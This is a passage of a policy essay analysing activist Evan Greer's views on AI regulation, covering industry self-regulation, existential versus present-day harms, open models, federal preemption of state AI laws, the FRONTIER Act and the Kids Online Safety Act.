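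Greer replied on Monday in a statement from Fight for the Future. "We can't trust the AI industry to regulate itself," she said, and she called the idea that its leaders were best placed to write AI policy for humanity "horseshit". She wanted Congress to listen to independent experts, researchers, civil society and the communities most affected, and she wanted rules that would not undermine open models or entrench the largest companies.

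David Sacks, a former Trump official, also suspected that the companies were seeking favorable rules, but he argued that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their calls were "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season stunt. Greer, by contrast, wanted strict government regulation.

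Amodei's plan gives some support to Greer's worry about present-day harms. An evaluator at Anthropic looking for rogue agents will not discover that a landlord's software is turning away tenants with housing vouchers. But the plan doesn't prevent Congress from dealing with such landlords in another law.

Her statement also goes further than her statements from 2023 and 2024, which were about harms already happening. The "existential threat" she described was first of all to "human rights and liberty", which she had long thought facial recognition endangered. Only the words "if not humanity itself" refer to existential risk in the usual sense.

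This looks like a change of emphasis rather than a change of mind, because she doesn't seem to have rejected existential risk earlier. She does not appear to have commented publicly on the 2023 open letters about AI risk or responded to the promises that seven companies made to the White House that July, which included security testing before release, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). Her 2026 remark about self-regulation would apply to those promises. She has consistently called for binding law written with less help from the companies.

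### Believing a warning from someone with an interest

Greer's statement sounds contradictory. She said "we can't really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say", then said in the next sentence that people should take them seriously about the danger. If people can't trust what the billionaires say, their warnings aren't a reason to be afraid.

The two sentences are compatible if Greer was separating the warning from the advice. If a chemical company announces that its product is poisonous, its neighbors should probably believe it, because the admission could hurt sales. But they shouldn't let the company decide how much of the chemical may go into the river, because its proposal could help sales.

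It is less clear that talk of danger hurts AI companies. It may make their products sound powerful and bring them rules they can accept. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Musk's past behavior is also a reason for doubt, since he signed the March 2023 pause letter and announced his own AI company that July.

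But self-interest can also lead people to deny a danger. At the Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios" in December 2023, Schumer asked each guest for the probability that AI would end in catastrophe. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Miller that the people who answered zero "coincided almost perfectly" with those who had a financial interest. This is one guest's impression of a room of 17, and Russell had signed the pause letter. Still, it weakens the case for dismissing existential risk as a sales pitch, because the investors and company people there were mostly the ones playing it down.

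The best response is to look for people who gain little either way. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Hinton and Bengio before the company heads among its signers. Their signatures make it hard to explain the warning as a corporate strategy, though they don't prove that the danger is real. Greer's call for Congress to hear from independent experts makes sense for the same reason, though some of those experts would tell Congress to worry about extinction first.

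### Does existential risk crowd out present-day harms?

Many critics of the industry think talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) made this argument in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European research and advocacy group. They objected to multiplying a small chance of extinction by a vast number of future lives, which makes any present harm look trivial. They added that focusing on extinction suits companies, because such "risks don't threaten current business models": either the catastrophe never comes and profits continue, or it comes and profits no longer matter.

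In a 2025 article, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested how headlines about AI affect public opinion, using three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in all. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. In every group, people were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones.

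That is good evidence that ordinary people can worry about more than one kind of AI danger at a time. It is weaker evidence about Congress. A survey participant can be very worried about two things without having to choose between them, but a committee has a limited number of hearings, and an experiment with headlines can't show how senators would use them.

The Schumer roadmap is a better test for Greer's purposes, and it doesn't fit the distraction theory well. The senators devoted one of their nine forums to doomsday scenarios. On artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, they mostly asked committees to define the term and estimate the risk. Loi and colleagues point out that a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy, a major backer of work on existential risk, had placed a staff member with Senator Heinrich. If that was meant to make extinction the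 plan's focus, it didn't succeed. The plan is most specific about research money and competition with China. If anything kept wrongful arrests and biased tenant scores out of the plan, it was enthusiasm for AI, and Greer's complaint in 2024 was about "flowery language" on innovation. She has not made the distraction argument in her main statements on AI law.

### Lobbying against safety bills

AI companies have often opposed safety rules, which is not what one would expect if they used such rules to keep out competitors. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* notes that Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential", but fifteen months later was lobbying against "a minor safety provision".

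The timing matches OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers to test for catastrophic risks and take precautions against them. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so most startups would have been exempt from its main requirements. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. After winning amendments, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

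This episode counts against the fourth step of Greer's argument, at least in its simple form, because SB 1047 would have put its costs on the biggest companies and several of them fought it. The episode fits the second step much better, since companies that shape the law to suit themselves will resist rules that bind them as readily as they support rules that bind their rivals. Greer's main complaint about the roadmap was that it required too little of companies.

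Greer's theory could become impossible to disprove. If a company that supports a rule is trying to capture it, and a company that opposes a rule is trying to escape it, then nothing a company does could count in its favor. A fairer test is whom the rule would burden most. Capture is a poor explanation when a company backs a rule that burdens it more than its competitors. Greer's suspicion is reasonable when the rule mostly restates what the company already does, or falls hardest on others. By this test, the offer to admit outside evaluators counts for more than a tweet, but how much more depends on what the evaluators are free to publish.

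### The dispute over open models

Greer's demand that Congress protect open models faces a serious objection. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block an account or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, nobody can do any of this, and users can also remove the safety training. In 2023 Palisade Research removed it from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. If an open model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's network, that help would be permanently available to everyone.

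The objection applies to swarms of AI agents, one of Greer's own fears. Someone running a swarm on a downloaded model wouldn't need a company's permission, and no company could switch it off.

Defenders of open models reply that secrecy is dangerous too. Mark Surman, president of the Mozilla Foundation, told Miller that a system is more secure when many people look for faults in it, and that tying future AI risks to open source was a "red herring". More than 1,700 people signed an October 2023 Mozilla statement that called faith in tight proprietary control "naive at best, dangerous at worst". The signers included employees of Meta, which was then releasing its own models openly, so there is self-interest on the open side of the debate too. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology said more modestly that both open and closed models carry risks.

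Another reply is that critics should count only the danger an open model adds beyond what people could already do with a search engine or a closed model. The US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency took roughly this approach in July 2024. It concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government monitor the risks. The agency was judging the models of 2024, and more capable ones have come out since.

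The reply about added danger works well when an open model only matches what is already easy to get, but it is much weaker for the first open model with a new and dangerous ability. Greer is also concerned about power, since a world in which three or four companies control all capable AI would be bad for the dissidents and small organizations her group tries to protect. Congress could take both concerns seriously by leaving open models alone unless tests found a specific dangerous ability that people couldn't get elsewhere. Greer has asked for rules that don't undermine open models, but she hasn't said whether she would accept that exception.

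## State laws, federal preemption and the limits Greer sets on regulation

Greer wants Congress to pass binding AI law, yet her group keeps defending state laws against Congress, mainly because Congress has done so little. Perrigo and Chow (2025) reported in *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation* that critics argued Congress had not passed significant new technology rules in decades, so a ban on state rules might leave AI with no rules at all.

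The AI moratorium proposed in 2025 would have canceled state protections without replacing them. For example, if one state requires landlords to tell applicants when software has scored them, and Congress cancels that law and passes nothing, applicants there lose the notice and nobody else benefits. If Congress instead requires the same notice nationwide, those applicants keep it and applicants in other states get it too.

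### The AI moratorium and the December 2025 order

The House approved the AI moratorium as part of President Trump's 2025 budget bill. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing limits on AI models and "automated decision systems" for ten years, with few exceptions. OpenAI and Google argued that a patchwork of state rules could hold back innovation.

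In June 2025 Fight for the Future asked supporters by email to phone their senators. "Alex", who signed the email, warned that the moratorium would block new rules against AI discrimination in housing, employment and healthcare, and could erase existing laws on facial recognition. Alex objected that Washington would take these protections away "without any alternative". Alex also praised Colorado and California, but acknowledged that people could disagree about exactly how to regulate AI.

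By then, to meet budget rules, senators had made accepting the moratorium a condition for states to get a share of $500 million in infrastructure money. Ted Cruz, who led the effort, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for children's online safety and people's rights over their own name and likeness. About 140 mostly left-leaning organizations replied that its vague terms would let companies challenge nearly any state law. Blackburn also heard from angry conservatives, including Steve Bannon, and abandoned the compromise.

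On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because the moratorium's Republican backers had given up once they lacked the votes. Thom Tillis cast the only vote to keep it, possibly by mistake, so Cruz must have voted to remove it.

Trump tried again without Congress on December 11, 2025, when he signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and made states that had them ineligible for some federal broadband money. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relied on lawsuits and financial pressure. EPIC's *Executive Order Outlines Concepts of Plan for AI Regulation* (2025) pointed out that Trump had offered no specific AI policy beyond removing barriers and encouraging adoption.

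That December, Matt Lane, Fight for the Future's senior policy counsel, objected mainly to preemption clauses in House bills on children's privacy and safety, but he said the group also opposed preemption of state AI rules. He said preemption "lowers the ceiling for privacy and protections, rather than raising the floor".

Greer herself does not appear to have commented publicly on the moratorium or the order, so the arguments above are Alex's and Lane's.

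The order's clearest result was in Colorado, whose 2024 AI Act dealt with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and housing. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the act in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement, and the court then blocked it. Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, gave this account of the case in a piece for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026).

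In May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for Colorado's act that relies mainly on notices. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that he did so before any court had ruled on the lawsuits, and that EPIC complained the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The state had amended the act before, so the lawsuits may not have been the only cause. Still, it gave up much of a law aimed at the kind of harm Greer wants legislators to deal with first.

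### The federal bills of 2026 and the state laws they target

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them. Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn today's floor into "a federal ceiling".

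The draft was better than the moratorium because it would have required large developers to publish safety plans and exposed them to fines of up to $1 million a day. LawAI, a legal research institute, thought Congress should reject it as written but said a similar bill with narrower preemption would be "an excellent first step".

The sponsors narrowed it in July with the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the preemption clause is aimed at laws like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. These laws apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the largest and most powerful models.

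California's SB 53 is an example of the state laws Congress would be replacing. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), written shortly before the bill became law, its main duties fall on developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the bill defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The bill also gives legal protection to employees who report serious dangers.

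Greer does not appear to have taken a public position on the California, New York or Illinois law. Encode (2025), an AI policy group that sponsored SB 53, organized a letter asking Governor Newsom to support the bill, and Fight for the Future did not sign it. That is weak evidence of her views, since groups skip letters for many reasons. But SB 53 does little about the harms Greer has campaigned on. For example, none of the known wrongful arrests would count as a catastrophic risk under the law. The law is more relevant to the fear she expressed in September 2026 about swarms of AI agents, because its definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

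Trahan and Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would require more of the largest companies than SB 53 does, including independent audits every year. California's legislators dropped independent audits from SB 53. The federal bill would leave states free to regulate companies that use AI, so a state could still ban face scanning in shops or restrict tenant scores. But states could not impose stricter duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing or incident reporting.

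In November Trahan proposed changing that too. Under what she calls "floor preemption", state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. This is close to what Lane asked for, and to what the Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, had recommended a year earlier.

At the start of December 2026, Congress had not passed a law preempting state AI rules. Democrats will control both chambers in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects state laws to keep differing, though a federal standard is possible.

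### Meta's change of mind on KOSA

Greer addressed AI preemption most clearly in a statement about children's safety. The Senate's version of KOSA would give social media companies a "duty of care", requiring them to take reasonable steps to keep their design features from causing certain harms to minors, such as eating disorders. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce this duty.

In June 2026 Axios reported that the White House was negotiating a trade with senators. Under the proposal described in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026), Congress would block state AI regulation for three years and, in exchange, pass KOSA, federal age verification and a bill against unauthorized digital replicas of people. Blackburn, who was leading the work on the text, had said a year earlier that Congress couldn't block state AI laws until it had passed legislation like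 KOSA.

Meta then dropped its opposition to KOSA. Greer said in Fight for the Future's *Meta Latest Big Tech Company to Back KOSA* that the company did so to work with Blackburn and Trump and "get what they really want: AI preemption".

The timing and Meta's record both support her. Meta had opposed KOSA until reports of the trade appeared, and the Brennan Center named it, with Google and OpenAI, among the companies that pushed for sweeping immunity from state AI rules in 2025. Wanting that immunity would give Meta an obvious reason to stop fighting KOSA if the two came in one package.

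But this evidence is circumstantial. Fight for the Future's release says Meta had also lobbied for the App Store Accountability Act, which was reportedly in the package. That bill would make app stores check users' ages, moving a cost from Meta to Apple and Google, and this could have been reason enough for Meta to support the package. Microsoft, Snap and X had endorsed KOSA by early 2024 without any such trade.

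Greer gave a second explanation that fits poorly with the first. She said large companies want laws like KOSA because these laws let them keep harvesting data, hurt their competitors and blame the government for censorship. If KOSA were that good for Meta, it would not have needed AI preemption as a reward. Both explanations can be true only if Meta expected KOSA to hurt it, but less than state AI laws would. Greer seems to have meant something like this when she spoke of "the low price of their support".

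### Greer's limit on regulation

Greer opposes any rule that lets officials or companies suppress speech, even if its sponsors present it as a curb on Big Tech. She objects to KOSA partly because the FTC would enforce it. She said the agency had made transgender rights a target and would be able to "control what you see online". She also said Blackburn sees the bill as a way to protect children from "the transgender".

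"Control" is too strong a word, because KOSA would not let the FTC delete posts, but the law would put indirect pressure on platforms. Suppose a platform recommends a video of a trans teenager talking about coming out, and the FTC suggests that such videos make children anxious. The platform might win in court, but the case could cost millions and the video earns almost nothing. The cheapest response is to stop showing similar videos to anyone who might be a minor. Greer's own example was a company that censors LGBTQ suicide hotlines for teenagers and then claims to be "just following the law".

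Her group applied the same principle to AI in July 2026. As Trump's December order required, the FTC had proposed a policy that would treat an AI developer as deceptive if it steered its model's answers toward undisclosed "ideological objectives". The developer could remedy the violation with a prominent disclaimer. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) told the FTC that the policy would make the agency a judge of truth. They compared the policy to ordering a newspaper to change its editorial practices or print a government-approved warning.

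The three groups also said they would oppose such power under "a Commission of any composition", including one that wanted to correct what chatbots say about climate science or vaccines. This is important for judging Greer's position because it shows that the groups objected to the power itself, not only to Trump's appointees having it.

The groups still thought the FTC could punish false advertising and police how AI companies handle data. They thought Congress could probably require developers to disclose facts such as a model's training sources or its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives it). They did not think performance tests were reliable enough to require yet.

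But an AI company could use the groups' argument that the FTC "may not regulate the substance of what their systems say" against a state law on what a chatbot may tell a suicidal teenager. The December order encourages such arguments. It told the Commerce Department to look for state AI laws that may conflict with the First Amendment, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Executive Order to challenge or deter state laws*. Laws on face scanning or tenant scores are safer from this argument, because they restrict what a company does to someone with the software's output.

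Greer's limit also allows some emergency powers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A hostile secretary might abuse this power, but would have to point to a threat of mass casualties or enormous damage, and the developer could go to court. The secretary would therefore have much less freedom to choose targets than an official enforcing a duty to prevent anxiety.

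### The case for one national standard

Supporters of federal preemption worry that companies will have to follow dozens of different laws. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* reports that US legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, nearly all of them in the states. The burden could be heaviest for small firms. If 20 states each required a $15,000 annual audit of hiring software, a five-person company selling in all of them would pay $300,000 a year, whereas one national audit might cost it $15,000.

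State laws can also conflict, for example if one state required a company to adjust its software for racial bias and another forbade it. Developers usually train a model once for the whole country, so a strict rule in California can affect customers in Ohio, who never voted for it. California's legislators accepted a version of this argument when they passed SB 53, which stops the state's cities and counties from regulating frontier models.

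Most bills never become law, however, so 1,000 bills is a poor measure of the burden. Companies can often satisfy several laws by following the strictest one. When the FTC claimed that state laws requiring deception would conflict with federal law, the three groups replied that it had not identified any such law. States can also exempt small firms from a law's main duties, as SB 53 does.

The argument for a single national standard is strongest for the training of models and weakest for their use. A city that bans face scanning in its shops imposes nothing on shops elsewhere. Nearly all of Greer's demands concern uses, so she could accept a national standard for training without giving up much. Lane opposes preemption of "state AI regulations" without distinguishing training from use. One reason for caution about dividing the rules this way is that courts would have to decide where development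 ends and use begins. A state that required bias tests before a company could sell tenant-scoring software might be regulating either one.

### The case for KOSA

KOSA's supporters point to children who have been badly hurt. An art installation in Los Angeles in February 2026 showed pictures of 50 children who, according to its organizers, died because of online harm. Platforms choose features that keep children scrolling or let strangers contact them, and one family can do little about the design of a platform that all their child's friends use. A duty of care would make companies pay for harms they now have little financial reason to prevent. KOSA's sponsors say it regulates design and does not let the FTC sue over the content of posts.

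Legislation on children's online safety has broad support in Congress. *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (Hagen, 2026) reported that a Senate committee approved the bill unanimously in August. The House had passed its own package in June, and Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) described a dispute between the chambers over the duty of care.

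Opponents reply that design and content are hard to separate, because a recommendation system harms or helps a child mostly through what it recommends. They also expect that companies will check everyone's age. Joe Mullin, writing for Techdirt, acknowledged that the KOSA section of the House package says it doesn't require age verification, but argued that other parts would push services to verify ages. An adult who has to show identification may decide not to read about abortion or gender.

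This reply is persuasive against a broad duty enforced by an agency that takes orders from the president, but much less so against a narrow rule, such as one that turns off messages from strangers by default on minors' accounts. Lane seems to have recognized this in December 2025, when he said some of the House's changes moved KOSA toward "a rights-affirming piece of legislation". Greer's complaint that KOSA leaves companies free to harvest data suggests she would rather start with privacy rules, which would limit what platforms can do without asking officials to judge posts.

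### Whether the states are safer

Greer fears hostile federal officials, but states have them too. A state attorney general who wanted LGBTQ material taken down could be as dangerous to a small website as the FTC. Florida and Texas restricted how social media companies moderate posts, and those laws led to the 2024 Supreme Court decision that the three groups relied on in their comments to the FTC. Texas also requires age checks on pornography sites, and the Court upheld that law in 2025.

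There is still a good reason to prefer many legislatures to one. A bad federal law affects everyone, and if it preempts state laws, no state can offer more protection. When a state passes a bad law, the harm falls mainly on people in that state, and neighboring states can show that a better law works. This difference matters most to people who expect to lose national elections.

However, a state law can affect people in other states if a company finds it cheaper to run one system for the whole country. A Texas speech rule could then affect a teenager in Massachusetts, just as a California safety rule could. Greer can't consistently welcome this effect for AI safety laws while ignoring it for censorship laws.

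Her position is consistent if she treats state power as one means of defending people's rights. Lane said the group was against preemption "when it comes to defending human rights", which fits this reading. On that view, Congress should set minimum protections for privacy, equal treatment and speech, and states should be free to add to them but not to take them away. The First Amendment already provides some of this protection for speech.

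Deciding which state laws add protection is difficult. A Texas legislator could say an age check protects people because it keeps children away from harmful material, while Greer would object that it makes adults give up their privacy to read. Congress would have to specify which rights it was protecting, and a federal floor written by KOSA's supporters could let Texas's age-check law stand.
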